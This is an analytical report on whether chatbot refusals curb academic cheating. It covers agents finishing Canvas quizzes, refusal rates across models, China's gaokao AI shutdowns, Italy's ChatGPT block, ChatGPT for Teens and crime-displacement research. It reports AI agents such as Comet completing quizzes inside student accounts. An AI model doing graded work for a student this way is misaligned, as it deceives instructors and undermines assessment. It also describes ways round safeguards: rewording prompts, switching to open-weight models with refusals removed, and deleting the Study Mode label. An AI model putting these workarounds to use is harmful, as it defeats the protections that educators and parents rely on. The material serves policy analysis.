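The evidence on quizzes themselves consists of demonstrations. Mills, who teaches a writing course online, tried Perplexity's Comet browser in its student mode on a free account with Canvas, a widely used learning platform, and it immediately began completing quizzes. The University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* describes a demonstration by David Wiley in which OpenAI's agent signed in to Canvas, looked up what was due, completed a quiz and wrote a brief text for an assignment. Tim Mousel showed an agent finding and completing assignments that were due. California Virtual Campus' *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI*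 (2025) lists Manus as another agent that can do such work.

These educators wanted to raise the alarm, so they had more reason to publish a demonstration of an agent finishing a quiz than of one declining it. Their demonstrations show that agents will sometimes take quizzes, but we can't estimate a refusal rate from them. They also go out of date quickly. For example, Mills also tried OpenAI's Atlas browser, which OpenAI had scheduled to stop working on 9 August 2026, according to Tabbit's *AI browser comparison 2026* (2026), a guide by the maker of a rival browser.

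*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents' technical and safety features, notes that ChatGPT's agent asks for approval before sensitive operations, while Comet carries on by itself once started. A request for approval is unlikely to stop a student who wants a quiz done, however. The Index found no safety evaluations specific to Comet. Pangram's *Cheating beyond ChatGPT* reports that when a student showed Comet completing a quiz, Perplexity's chief executive told the student not to do it. Pangram sells software that detects AI writing, so it has an interest in the subject. The chief executive's reply addressed the user's behaviour rather than the product's, and it came after Comet had completed the quiz.

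### What the makers of learning platforms say

Platforms may be unable to fully block agents that don't refuse. *Ai agents cheating school students* reports that Instructure, which makes Canvas, told The Verge it "will never be able to completely disallow AI agents" and can't control tools that run on a student's own device. Yun Moh, who had asked Instructure to block agents, told the same outlet that IT staff had looked for signs of agents, such as several quizzes submitted very quickly, but that agents can change their patterns. Mills found Moh's request on Canvas's forum marked "Will not consider". A later post there, *Block AI Agents from Logging in to Canvas*, repeats the request.

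Anthology, which makes the competing platform Blackboard, takes much the same view in *Responding to the Threat of AI Agents in Pedagogy*. An agent that logs in with a student's password looks like the student, so Anthology considers it very difficult to detect and says that education technology companies can't detect such agents alone. The Modern Language Association, which represents scholars of language and literature, called in October 2025 for lawmakers and platform companies to help institutions block agents, according to 404 Media's *What's the point of school when AI can do your homework*.

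Mills suggests that AI companies could instruct their agents not to complete work inside student accounts on Canvas, Moodle, Blackboard and D2L, or label the agents so that websites can recognise them. One reader commented that another AI would quickly take their place, perhaps an open-weight model that an entrepreneur had packaged for cheats. The reader is probably right about determined cheaters. But Mills' proposal has an advantage over refusals in a chat, because an agent can read the web address and doesn't have to guess whether a question is part of a live assessment. Far fewer honest students want an agent to submit a quiz for them than want a chatbot to explain one. Some courses do assign work with agents, so there would still be some false refusals, but this looks like the place where a company could refuse most cheats with the least harm to everyone else.

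### How near the next assistant is

Someone refused by one assistant can try another, and refusal rates varied widely in the tests. In Meguimtsop and Acuna's baseline runs, three open-weight models refused very few of the most covert requests: 8.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 5.6% for Llama 4 Maverick and 4.1% for Qwen 2.5 72B. A person who tried both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 2.5 72B would therefore be refused by both at most 4.1% of the time. GPT-4o, which is not an open-weight model, was also lenient (72.5%).

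Most regular users already have a second assistant they can turn to. The active users surveyed for *Beyond Benchmarks* had used an average of 2.83 assistants in the previous six months, and more than half had used at least three. The researchers recruited mainly through technology forums on Reddit, about four in five respondents used AI daily or almost daily, and 22% were students, so an average pupil has probably used fewer assistants. But someone who has used only one can switch by opening another browser tab, and 38 of the 41 DeepSeek users who reported their plan paid nothing.

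Strict refusals may steer people towards lenient products. When asked about their biggest frustration with AI chat, 26 of 170 respondents complained of censorship, including refusals of legitimate requests. Among the 26 Grok users who rated their reasons for choosing it, content policy ranked highest. These numbers are very small, and the users may have been thinking more of political jokes than homework. But Grok was among the least resistant models in Alemi and Ginsparg's test, so a student who switched to it to avoid refusals in general would have ended up with a model useful for cheating.

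### Open-weight models as substitutes

Users can remove an open-weight model's refusals. They also don't need an account that a company could suspend, and if the company later tightens its policy, the copy on their laptop isn't affected. These differences matter only if the model is good enough to be worth using.

Jiang and colleagues also tested the same models' competence as tutors, which allows a rough comparison. The models had to pick every good reply to a student, and no bad one, from a list of five. One group of questions was about solving problems and included real exercises in subjects such as mathematics and physics.

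| Model | Weights | Gave the improper help requested | Wrong on problem-solving questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 27.0% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 42.8% | 30.4% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | Open | 79.0% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | 81.6% | 29.5% |

DeepSeek-V3 was about as good as GPT-4o and gave improper help nearly twice as often. It is far too large for an ordinary computer, so most students would use it through a website, where the operator can add filters. GLM-Z1-9B can run on a good laptop and did only slightly worse than GPT-4o. Picking good replies from a list isn't the same as sitting an exam, and Claude's lead shows that a cheat who switched models could still lose some marks. But these are 2025 models, and open-weight models have improved a great deal since. A current one is almost certainly good enough for cheating in most school exams and introductory university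 courses. The loss in quality would matter more in advanced work, where the strongest commercial models are still better.

Installing a model takes some preparation, so it suits someone who plans to cheat on a term's coursework better than someone who decides to cheat halfway through a test.

### What no test of models can measure

*Relying on LLMs* (2026) asked a few computer science students what they would do after a refusal, as part of interviews about their use of chatbots. Six of the students interviewed had shared chat logs from course quizzes. Five of the six had used a chatbot to solve the quiz, and four admitted that near a deadline they copied the answers and never went back to them. Two of the six said they would switch models if one refused. The other four may have thought the same without mentioning it, and the two might not have switched in practice.

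Six students are too few to settle the matter, but a student can give up after a refusal, whereas a benchmark script records it and sends the next of its 1,350 prompts. The tests can therefore estimate the catch rate, d, and show how easily a refused user could find another wording or app that works, but not the abandonment rate, q, because nobody in them decides whether to stop or carry on.

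## What happened when chatbot help was withheld

Companies and a regulator have each withheld chatbot help from large groups of people at once. Chinese companies switched off photo-based question solving during the national university entrance exam in 2025 and 2026. Since August 2026, OpenAI has steered teenagers who seem to want a homework shortcut towards guided help. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023. The Italian block was unrelated to cheating, but its effects are the best documented of the three because researchers could compare Italians with people in nearby countries who kept access.

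### China's gaokao shutdowns

The gaokao decides university admission for most Chinese school leavers, and about 13.4 million people took it in June 2025. Ding (2025) reported in *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam* that Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi suspended photo recognition during exam hours from 7 to 10 June. Users who asked why were told that the function was unavailable to keep the exams fair. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao still accepted photos on 9 June but refused to answer questions about a photo of a test paper. Qwen replied that the service was frozen during exam hours, and Doubao replied that the picture broke the rules.

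Yuanbao and Kimi rejected every photo. Qwen and Doubao apparently had to judge whether a photo showed a test paper, which makes their responses more like ordinary refusals. A candidate could try photographing a single question without the heading. Someone revising from an old paper would presumably have met the same refusal.

Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* (2026) reports that in 2025 all four apps disabled both photo recognition and question answering during exam hours. That conflicts with what Ding saw in Qwen and Doubao on 9 June, although the companies may have changed their settings during the four days.

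In 2026 the public had more warning. China Central Television reported on 29 May, nine days before the exam, that the major AI platforms would block photo recognition and explanations during the exam but still answer everyday questions. School homework apps would also restrict question answering. The notice gave honest users time to plan around the shutdown, but it also gave cheats time to find a tool that would keep working.

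### Whom a shutdown can stop when phones are banned

The gaokao authorities already ban phones from the exam hall, jam signals and use AI systems to look for abnormal behaviour. To get help from Yuanbao, a candidate would therefore have to smuggle in a device, find a signal and photograph the paper unnoticed. Someone who goes to that much trouble has probably checked in advance which tools will work.

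An accomplice outside the hall who receives a photo of the paper and sends back answers can get AI help even more easily, by using a foreign chatbot or an open-weight model on a computer. Alibaba itself has released Qwen models that anyone can download, and it can't switch those off for exam week.

The shutdown could still hinder a candidate working alone. Someone hiding a phone from an overhead camera can photograph a question in a second but can't easily type out a long one, and a geometry diagram is hard to type at all. Without photo recognition, cheating takes longer and the candidate is more likely to get caught.

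Chinese internet users disagreed about the shutdown in 2026, according to Asia Business Daily. Some asked why AI companies needed to do anything when exam security was already so strict. Many others answered that traditional surveillance can't keep up with hidden devices and fast AI. They have a point if some devices do get through, but then the shutdown can prevent cheating only by the few candidates who have one.

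The shutdown affected many more people who weren't sitting the exam. Mothership's *China shuts down AI tools during national 'gaokao' exams to prevent cheating* (2025) reports that the companies made no official statements in 2025, and that the news spread mainly through university students who had lost tools they used for schoolwork. One user of Weibo, a Chinese social network, could not upload pictures to DeepSeek and complained of having to download ChatGPT again. ChatGPT isn't officially available in China, so this user had apparently got round that block before. One post is weak evidence of how many people switched, but an accomplice could also have switched to ChatGPT.

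The messages in the apps also reached mostly people who weren't taking an exam, and the candidates already knew the rule.

A complete shutdown refuses everyone, so on the apps that take part, the catch rate and the false-refusal rate are both 100%. Suppose 1,000 candidates would have used those apps to cheat, and a million other people wanted to upload a photo during exam hours. If cheating in the gaokao were only ten times as bad as a delayed upload, the shutdown would do more harm than good even if every blocked cheat gave up. If it were 10,000 times as bad, the shutdown would do more good than harm once more than 10% of them gave up. The higher ratio isn't absurd, since a dishonestly won university place can change the life of the person who missed out on it, while most homework photos can wait until the evening.

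The reports by Ding, Asia Business Daily and Mothership contain no figures on cheating before and after the shutdowns, and such figures would be hard to interpret. Asia Business Daily dates the full introduction of the AI restrictions to 2025, and Mothership reports that several regions planned to introduce software in the same year to compare classroom footage with 40 models of abnormal behaviour. The software could have changed the number of cheats caught, either by detecting more of them or by deterring candidates from cheating. The shutdown also covered the whole country at once, so there was no comparison group of candidates with working chatbots.

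### Italy's block of ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority announced its block on ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, citing privacy concerns, and OpenAI disabled access for users in Italy until 28 April. Economists and management researchers then studied the block's effects using GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. GitHub keeps a public, time-stamped record of much of what its users do.

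The research uses difference-in-differences. If Italian output falls by 10% from one week to the next and French output falls by 4%, the estimated effect of the block is a drop of roughly 6 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if output in the two countries would have changed at the same rate without the block.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. That figure refers only to the chance that a user published a release, a packaged version of a program that others can install. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, that chance fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 2.4%. Their other activity showed no clear change, nor did any measure for users who listed no organisation.

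A year later, the same economists replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They found no clear change in overall output, although Italian users closed fewer issues (reports of bugs and other tasks). During the block, people with newer accounts, from 2017 onwards, were about 8% more likely to do some productive work on a given day, and project owners accepted more of the changes these users proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with errors they struggled to spot, or that it had been distracting them.

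In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed programmers for 16 weeks, matching Italian users with French and Portuguese users who had similar profiles and past activity. Output, measured as the number of projects started, code updates made and changes proposed in a week, fell by 6.4% during the block. Among the newest quarter of users, it fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after access returned. More experienced users showed no clear change.

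| | GitHub users | Compared with | Period | Result in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Over 8,000 | Austria, France | Two working days before and two after | Chance of a release down about 50% |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days before and four after | No clear overall change in output |
| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | France, Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during, four after | Output down 6.4% |

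Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the shorter period that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied, arguing that a few days can't capture the cycle of designing, writing and testing software. That can't be the whole explanation, because in Bonabi and colleagues' own weekly estimates the largest fall, 7.9%, came in the first week of the block. That week includes all four days in which Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall fall.

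The choice of measure may also matter. Bonabi and colleagues counted actions, while Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a user did anything on a given day, though they report broadly similar results using counts. The two teams also chose different comparison countries and defined new and experienced users differently. It isn't clear which of these differences explains their different results. The 50% figure is not a good guide to how the block affected output or beginners. The block probably had at most a small effect on output, and whether it hurt or helped beginners remains unsettled.

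### Where the blocked users went

Italians began looking for ways round the block almost at once. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated what would have happened in Italy without the block, using other EU countries that had followed similar trends, a method called synthetic control. On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the block, Google searches about VPNs were 0.52 higher than this estimate on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap faded over the next three days. The scale measures searches relative to all Google searches in the country, so it shows a surge of interest but not how many people were searching.

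They also looked at Tor, a network that hides where its users are. Over that working week, about 9% more Italians than expected connected through Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points that are harder for firewalls to identify. The number using Tor's ordinary entry points hardly changed.

Kreitmeir and Raschky think people stopped searching for a workaround because they had found one. But people who gave up would also have stopped searching. Without daily figures for VPN use, or a count of the Italians who wanted ChatGPT that week, nobody can use these numbers to calculate what share of people gave up.

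Bonabi and colleagues found no evidence that many programmers had switched to another AI tool. They argue partly that there was no rival chatbot to switch to. They date the EU launch of Google's Bard to July 2023 and the European launch of Anthropic's Claude to May 2024. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that both were accessible during the block. The launch dates are more convincing, at least for official access. Anyone who used a VPN to reach Bard could also have used it to reach ChatGPT.

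GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code as a programmer types, remained available in Italy. Bonabi and colleagues tested indirectly for a switch to Copilot by comparing projects in programming languages that it fully supported with projects in other languages. If many people had switched, the block should have reduced output less in the supported languages. Output fell by 5.2% in those languages and by 8.5% in the others. The gap is in the direction that switching would produce, but it is small enough to be due to chance, so the test can't rule out a moderate amount of switching. Copilot also cost money, which would have put off some people used to free ChatGPT.

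Bonabi and colleagues checked whether VPN use had affected their estimates by repeating the analysis with only the first week of the block, when they assumed few people had a VPN running. The estimates barely changed. But Kreitmeir and Raschky found that searches for VPNs jumped that week, so the assumption is doubtful. If some people did get back to ChatGPT then, the true effect of losing it was larger than the estimates.

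### Why blocked programmers differ from refused cheats

A programmer without ChatGPT can still finish the job by reading documentation, asking a colleague or working more slowly. Many of the people in these studies wouldn't have used ChatGPT on a given day anyway. Someone who is refused while cheating has just asked for an answer and may have no honest way to produce it before the exam ends, so they should feel a stronger urge to find a substitute.

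Programmers also had more reason to accept the block than a cheating student has to accept a refusal. Many employers prohibit VPNs and Tor on their networks, so programmers who got round the block at work could have got into trouble. A student who cheats has already decided to break a rule, and may get round a refusal just by deleting the word "exam", whereas Italians had to install software to get round the block.

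However, setting up a VPN in the first week of April restored access to ChatGPT for the whole month, so it was well worth the effort. But a refusal affects only one request, and a student who wanted help with a single homework question might not bother to look elsewhere.

If Bonabi and colleagues are right, though, the block offers some support for the claim that friction stops people. People could get back to ChatGPT with a VPN, and guides to doing so circulated online, but output was still lower on average over the four weeks. Some people apparently neither regained access nor found anything as good. But the estimates for the second and third weeks, taken separately, are too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. ChatGPT was also only a few months old in April 2023 and had few rivals. Most regular users of AI now have a second assistant, so a block on one product would probably cause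 much more switching today.

### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users aged 13 to 17, on 18 August 2026. If a teenager asks for the answer to an algebra problem, the app's homework reminder may steer them towards Study Mode, where they might get a question about the first step, a hint if they are stuck and a check that they have understood.

It is unclear how firm these reminders are, because OpenAI describes them in two ways. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that they redirect teenagers to Study Mode, but *ChatGPT for Teens*, a help page, says only that they "may suggest" it. If a teenager can dismiss the suggestion and get the answer in the same chat, the reminder isn't really a refusal. It would then work only on teenagers who are willing to give up a shortcut that is still available.

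Teenagers can normally switch Study Mode off. On a computer, they place the cursor beside the Study label and press Backspace, according to OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*. OpenAI warns that Study Mode sometimes gives a direct answer even when it is on.

Parents can make the mode harder to avoid with Study Hours, a schedule that starts new chats in Study Mode at chosen times. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that teenagers can't change settings that a parent manages while their accounts are linked. But Study Hours control only how a chat starts, so a teenager may still be able to remove the Study Mode label afterwards. They also don't apply to existing chats, so a teenager could open one before Study Hours begin and go back to it later. Custom versions of ChatGPT and Projects, the app's folders for related work, are exempt too.

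Many families will never use parental controls. *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that both the parent and the teenager have to opt in, and a teenager who relies on shortcuts has an obvious reason not to. At universities, administrators of certain ChatGPT Edu workspaces can require Study Mode so that students can't turn it off, though students can presumably still log in to a personal account.

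All of this depends on OpenAI knowing who is a teenager. The company does not verify everyone's age, but it places people in the teen version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its software predicts that they are under 18. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the software may consider the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use the account and how old the account is. The prediction can override the date of birth someone entered, so teenagers who lie about their age may still be placed in the teen version. A teenager using a parent's account would probably be harder to detect. Adults mistaken for teenagers can prove their age through an outside company, Persona.

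OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, published on 7 October 2026, discusses early progress with the teen version, including how teenagers use its learning tools. Usage figures alone can't show whether the reminder reduces cheating. A teenager who works through one problem in Study Mode may paste the next into Gemini, and one who ignores the reminder may be checking finished homework. OpenAI could learn more by showing the reminder to a random half of the teenagers who would trigger it and comparing what the two halves do next, though it would still see only what happened inside ChatGPT.

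### Whether a default can change much

In *A Principal and a Student Reviewed the New ChatGPT for Teens* (Weldon, 2026), Laura Yeager, an elementary school principal in Oklahoma, asked the teen version of ChatGPT for a study guide to *Of Mice and Men*. It instead gave her questions about the characters and the meaning of events. She approved of this, but it also shows that the chatbot can redirect students from help that few teachers would object to, such as reading a study guide.

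Yeager objected mainly that students can use many other AI programs, and that those who want to plagiarise or take shortcuts will find a way. She also suspected that OpenAI wanted to reduce its liability and move some responsibility to parents. If so, the company has a reason to keep the reminder whether or not it prevents cheating.

One could reply that Yeager is describing teenagers who have already made up their minds. Many others open ChatGPT in the evening wanting to be finished, and take whatever it offers first. If it offers a hint, some of them will follow it, just as people leave most of their phone settings unchanged. A default could therefore change what most users do, even though any of them could get around it.

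This is plausible but easy to overstate. People leave their phone settings alone partly because they don't care much about them, but a teenager with three worksheets left cares a lot about getting the answers. The setting also takes one keystroke to change, and classmates will tell each other how to do it. Outside Study Hours, ordinary chats don't start in Study Mode, so the default applies only after the teenager accepts the reminder's suggestion.

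Even if Yeager is right about nearly every teenager who wants a shortcut, the reminder could still do slightly more good than harm. In the earlier example, an assistant refused 600 cheating requests and 360 honest ones. If it had redirected them all instead, and the harm to an honest student of getting a hint were a fiftieth of the harm of one copied assignment, the break-even abandonment rate would be 1.2%.

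## What earlier limits on crime and on cheating services did

The worry that refusals only move cheating elsewhere resembles an old objection to policing, that burglars will move to the next street if officers guard this one. Criminologists have tested that objection hundreds of times. Regulators, universities and homework websites were trying to stop cheating long before chatbots, but they measured the results much less carefully.

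### How criminologists look for displacement

To find out whether a measure moved crime elsewhere, researchers usually count crimes before and after it in three areas. The treated area gets the measure, such as extra patrols or better locks. The catchment area, which surrounds the treated area, is where displaced crime would most likely turn up. A similar area elsewhere is the control, which shows how crime would probably have changed without the measure.

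Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*, used the weighted displacement quotient, which divides the change in crime in the catchment area by the change in the treated area, after adjusting both for the control area. Suppose burglaries fall from 100 to 70 in the treated area, rise from 50 to 62 in the catchment area and stay the same in the control area. The quotient is 12 divided by −30, or −0.4, which means that displacement cancelled 40% of the gain. A value of −1 would mean that it cancelled the whole gain. In the earlier example, where an assistant refuses 600 cheats and 480 of them cheat anyway, the equivalent figure is −0.8.

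The quotient is positive if crime falls in both areas. Criminologists call a fall in crime just outside the treated area a diffusion of benefits. Offenders may not know where the extra patrols stop, or may decide that the whole neighbourhood is no longer worth the trouble. Something similar would happen if ChatGPT refused to help a student and the student didn't try Gemini, assuming it would refuse too.

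Offenders can also wait for another time, change their method, pick another target or commit a different offence. A student who rewords a prompt or opens another chatbot has changed method. One who cheats on the next essay instead of the exam has changed target.

### What the reviews found

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes a crime harder, riskier or less rewarding at the point where it happens. Across 574 checks for displacement or diffusion of benefits, displacement appeared in 26% and diffusion in 27%. In the 13 evaluations that allowed gains and losses to be compared, displacement to nearby places, where it occurred, was on average smaller than the gain.

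Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks the results down by type, although its table adds up to 572 checks instead of 574:

| What could change | Checks | Displacement seen | Diffusion seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

The encouraging results on diffusion come mostly from the checks on place. In the other 300 checks, displacement appeared 28% of the time and diffusion 17%. The 49 checks on changes of method, the closest match to switching chatbots, found 11 signs of displacement and six of diffusion. That is too little evidence to conclude much, except that even this kind of displacement isn't inevitable.

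The 26% is the share of checks in which two reviewers recorded evidence "consistent with" displacement, with a slight shift counting as much as a large one. It is not the share of offenders who moved, so it doesn't follow that the other 74% gave up. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing recommends treating the percentages only as a general guide. An evaluation may also have found no displacement because it didn't measure the crimes or places that offenders moved to. For example, if a burglar switches to internet fraud, the local burglary figures improve.

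Other reviews mostly agree that displacement is partial. In Hesseling's review, 40% of 55 studies reported no displacement. Bowers and colleagues found 44 studies of policing focused on small areas, and could combine the results of 16. Crime fell in the treated areas. The catchment areas showed no clear change, though the results pointed towards diffusion. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) had more data. Of its 40 tests for displacement or diffusion, 29 pointed towards diffusion and 11 towards displacement, and on average crime fell slightly near the treated places.

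CREST's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, which covers studies published up to March 2021, reports that 38 of the 69 studies that looked for displacement found some. That is 55%, compared with 26% of checks in Guerette and Bowers. Part of the gap probably comes from counting studies instead of checks, since a study that checks for five kinds of displacement has five chances to find one. CREST still concludes that diffusion is more likely than displacement, because 30 of the 33 studies that measured diffusion found it. But researchers may be more inclined to report on diffusion when they have seen some, and more studies found displacement (38) than diffusion (30).

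### A large experiment in Bogotá

In 2016 Bogotá's city government doubled police patrols on some streets, improved services such as lighting on others, and did both or neither on the rest. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019), in *Place-based interventions at scale*, studied the effects on 1,919 randomly assigned streets and on tens of thousands of streets nearby. They estimate that over eight months the measures prevented only about 100 reported crimes on the treated streets, but increased crime in the city by about 800, or 2%, when nearby streets are included. Both figures could be due to chance, but the results make a citywide fall of more than 2% to 3% unlikely.

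The increase on each nearby street was tiny, and it added up only because there were so many such streets. Blattman and colleagues note that the typical earlier study had fewer than 30 treated places, which makes a small increase easy to miss. Some of those studies also looked only one or two blocks away.

Property crime accounted for the displacement, rising by about 990 in total while violent crime fell by 177. The difference between the two is unlikely to be due to chance. Blattman and colleagues suggest that someone who steals for money still wants the money after seeing a patrol, whereas a violent impulse may pass. Cheating in an exam looks more like theft in this respect, because the student wants the marks just as much after a refusal, at least until the exam ends.

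### Blocking the sites that sell essays

Australia made it an offence in 2020 to provide or advertise cheating services in higher education. Sellers face up to two years in prison and a fine of up to A$111,000, according to SBS, an Australian broadcaster. Since August 2022, the university regulator, TEQSA, has also had internet providers block sellers' websites. The education minister said the sites blocked in one round had been getting about 450,000 visits a month.

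TEQSA's *More cheating websites blocked* reports that Australian web traffic to cheating services was 50% lower in September to November 2022 than in the same months of 2021. ChatGPT can't have caused this fall, because OpenAI released it on 30 November, the last day of the period. If TEQSA also counted visits to sites it hadn't blocked, the fall can't be explained by students switching from blocked sites to other known ones.

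However, the pandemic was still keeping many Australian students at home in late 2021, so demand for bought essays may have fallen when they returned to campus even without blocking. TEQSA gave no figure for a country without blocking for comparison. A student using a VPN may not show up as Australian traffic, and one who buys through a private message never visits a website. Sellers also had other ways to reach students. TEQSA had acted against 841 social media accounts as well as almost 290 websites, according to its *Cheating websites blocked*.

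Many websites also remained available. Information Age's *Australians blocked from cheating sites* describes a TEQSA database of more than 2,333 suspected sellers, 579 of which targeted students at Australian institutions. The number of blocked sites later reached 475, according to TEQSA's *Websites blocked to protect students and academic integrity*, about a fifth of the number in the database. The blocked sites may have been the popular ones, in which case that fraction understates the effect of blocking. Visits to essay sellers probably fell, but these figures don't show how many students wrote their own essays as a result.

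England banned the sale and advertising of cheating services through the Skills and Post-16 Education Act 2022. The Act became law about seven months before ChatGPT appeared, so even a steep fall in essay sales afterwards would be weak evidence that the ban worked. Students could now get essays free from a chatbot, without the risk of blackmail by a seller. It is unknown whether the ban reduced cheating.

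### Rules and exam-time blocks at Chegg

Chegg sells students worked solutions and experts' answers to questions they send in. Its terms forbid using the answers to cheat, and Michigan Tech's *Faculty Guide to Chegg* (2021) quotes a specific ban on using the question service for tests that don't allow outside help. The ban is about as clear as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, but students routinely broke it. George Mason University's *A new cheating technique has professors outmatched* (2023) describes research by Jenelle Conaway and Taylor Wiesen on an accounting course. Nearly 13% of the students used Chegg during final exams in spring 2020, and nearly a quarter of the class used it during an exam that summer. Conaway thinks the true numbers were higher, because the research didn't count students who looked up similar questions already on the site.

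*Cheating and Chegg* (Broemer and Recktenwald, 2021) describes an engineering course with just over 200 students. Students took four exams in a supervised hall in early 2020 and then six online after the campus closed, with instructors watching over Zoom. Chegg supplied records of who had posted or viewed the exam questions, but only after repeated requests over about a month. The records showed that 71 students had used the site to cheat at least once. Of these, 17 had posted questions and 54 had only looked at answers.

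Only one question was posted during the supervised exams. Students in the same course with the same instructors evidently cheated this way much more once they were at home, as one would expect if many of them were marginal cheaters. The records don't cover copying from a neighbour in the hall, so total cheating may have risen by less. Most of the 71 also used Chegg fewer than five times, and some posted a single question and never went back for the answer. Broemer and Recktenwald suspect that guilt was the reason, though they also mention fear of an investigation and disappointing answers.

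Other details of the same case fit determined cheaters better. Students posted most questions at the start of an exam, which suggests they planned for the wait. Students also learned to cheat this way. Four posted questions in the first online exam, and the number later reached 11. The wait still hindered them. Chegg's experts answered 87 of the 123 questions posted during exams before time ran out, and a third of the 425 views came before an answer was available. A chatbot removes this delay, so students whose requests it doesn't refuse no longer face the wait that held some back in 2020.

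The experts were supposed to spot cheating themselves. Many of the submitted pictures had "exam" or "final exam" on them, but the experts solved the problems anyway. An AI model that refused even half of such requests would refuse more of them than the experts did.

In early 2021 Chegg launched Honor Shield, a free tool that stops its experts from answering exam questions that instructors have submitted in advance. According to Tennessee Tech (2022), instructors upload the questions 48 hours before the exam and choose a period of 4 to 24 hours during which Chegg blocks answers. From the uploads, Chegg knows which questions belong to an exam in progress, information that a chatbot lacks. Hardly any honest student would need an answer to an unpublished exam question during that period, so false refusals should be very rare. In the earlier model, even a tiny abandonment rate would therefore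 justify the block.

An AI company could offer something like Chegg's Honor Shield, but it would have the same weaknesses. Every instructor has to take part and trust the company with an exam students haven't seen. Broemer and Recktenwald call Honor Shield's effectiveness unclear and warn that it may not work for questions adapted from ones already on the site. Chegg also wouldn't name the students who tried to post during the exam. Honor Shield blocked answers only on Chegg, and they list Course Hero, Vedantu and Studydaddy as similar services. Chegg's records cover only its own site, so they couldn't show whether blocked students gave up or went to one of those services.

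### What happens when someone watches the exam

Proctoring means supervising an exam, in person or through a camera and software. If it prevents cheating, it should lower scores. The evidence is mixed. Chan and Ahn (2023) summarize earlier research in *Unproctored online exams provide meaningful assessment of student learning*. Some studies found no difference, while others found scores a few percent to nearly 20% higher without supervision. Students also tend to take longer when unsupervised. In *Impact of proctored examinations on students' performance*, Speth and Burr (2025) found both higher scores and longer times without supervision in undergraduate pharmacology.

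Looking up answers would produce higher scores and longer times, but both can also occur without cheating. Being watched through a webcam makes some people nervous, and a student at home may take longer because of a break or an interruption.

In their own research, Chan and Ahn instead tested whether the students who did well under supervision also did well without it. They studied about 2,000 students in 18 courses that had switched from supervised to unsupervised exams in spring 2020. The correlation between students' supervised and unsupervised scores was 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match. In the nine courses that they could compare with ordinary semesters, the correlation was 0.63 after the switch and 0.74 when all exams were in person, a difference that could be due to chance. They also reasoned that weak students had the most to gain from cheating, so cheating should have made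 supervised scores a poor guide to how those students did online. They found no sign of this, and concluded that cheating was either uncommon or not much use.

Neither conclusion follows easily. If cheating added ten marks to everyone's score, the ranking and the correlation would stay the same. Newton (2023), in *The validity of unproctored online exams is undermined by cheating*, replied that unproctored online exams are inherently insecure and therefore not meaningful. The Chegg records from the same spring are also strong evidence that cheating was common in at least some places.

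The scores come from a time when students had to search for an answer or wait for an expert. *Unmonitored Online Exams* compares two sections of a psychology course that took identical in-person exams during the term. The spring 2022 section took its final in person, while the spring 2023 section, after ChatGPT's release, took it online without supervision. Scores on the online final were significantly higher. The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent* reports that a take-home economics exam at Brown University averaged 96%, when 65% to 80% had been normal, and that scores fell sharply on a later in-person test. The professor suspects that most of the 86 students had used AI. But the tests may have differed in difficulty, and students who relied on AI may also have learned less.

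Supervision probably prevents some cheating in exams, and more now than in 2020. But exam scores can't show whether students who couldn't cheat there cheated in coursework instead. Shifting marks from essays to supervised exams limits the damage from this displacement, even if the university never measures it.

### How far the comparison with crime holds

The crime studies are mostly about places, and a burglar who moves to an unfamiliar street has to learn which houses are empty and how to get away. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, displacement is more likely when offenders are strongly motivated, are familiar with the alternatives and have opportunities close by. A student refused by one chatbot nearly always meets the last two conditions, since others are easy to reach and work in much the same way.

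Police patrols also make arrest more likely, and some of the drop in crime near patrolled streets presumably comes from offenders who overestimate how far that risk extends. A student who tries a second chatbot risks only another refusal. Together with the Bogotá results, this difference is a good reason not to apply to chatbots the conclusion that the benefits of policing spread to nearby areas as often as crime moves there.

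On the other hand, offenders didn't have far to go either. Many of these studies looked for displaced crime within a block or two, and still found less than critics expected. The most likely reason is that many offenders aren't very committed. For example, after police closed off a street prostitution market in London, many of the women, who had taken up the trade mainly as an easy way to make money, gave it up altogether. The students who looked at Chegg once or twice seem to have been similarly uncommitted.

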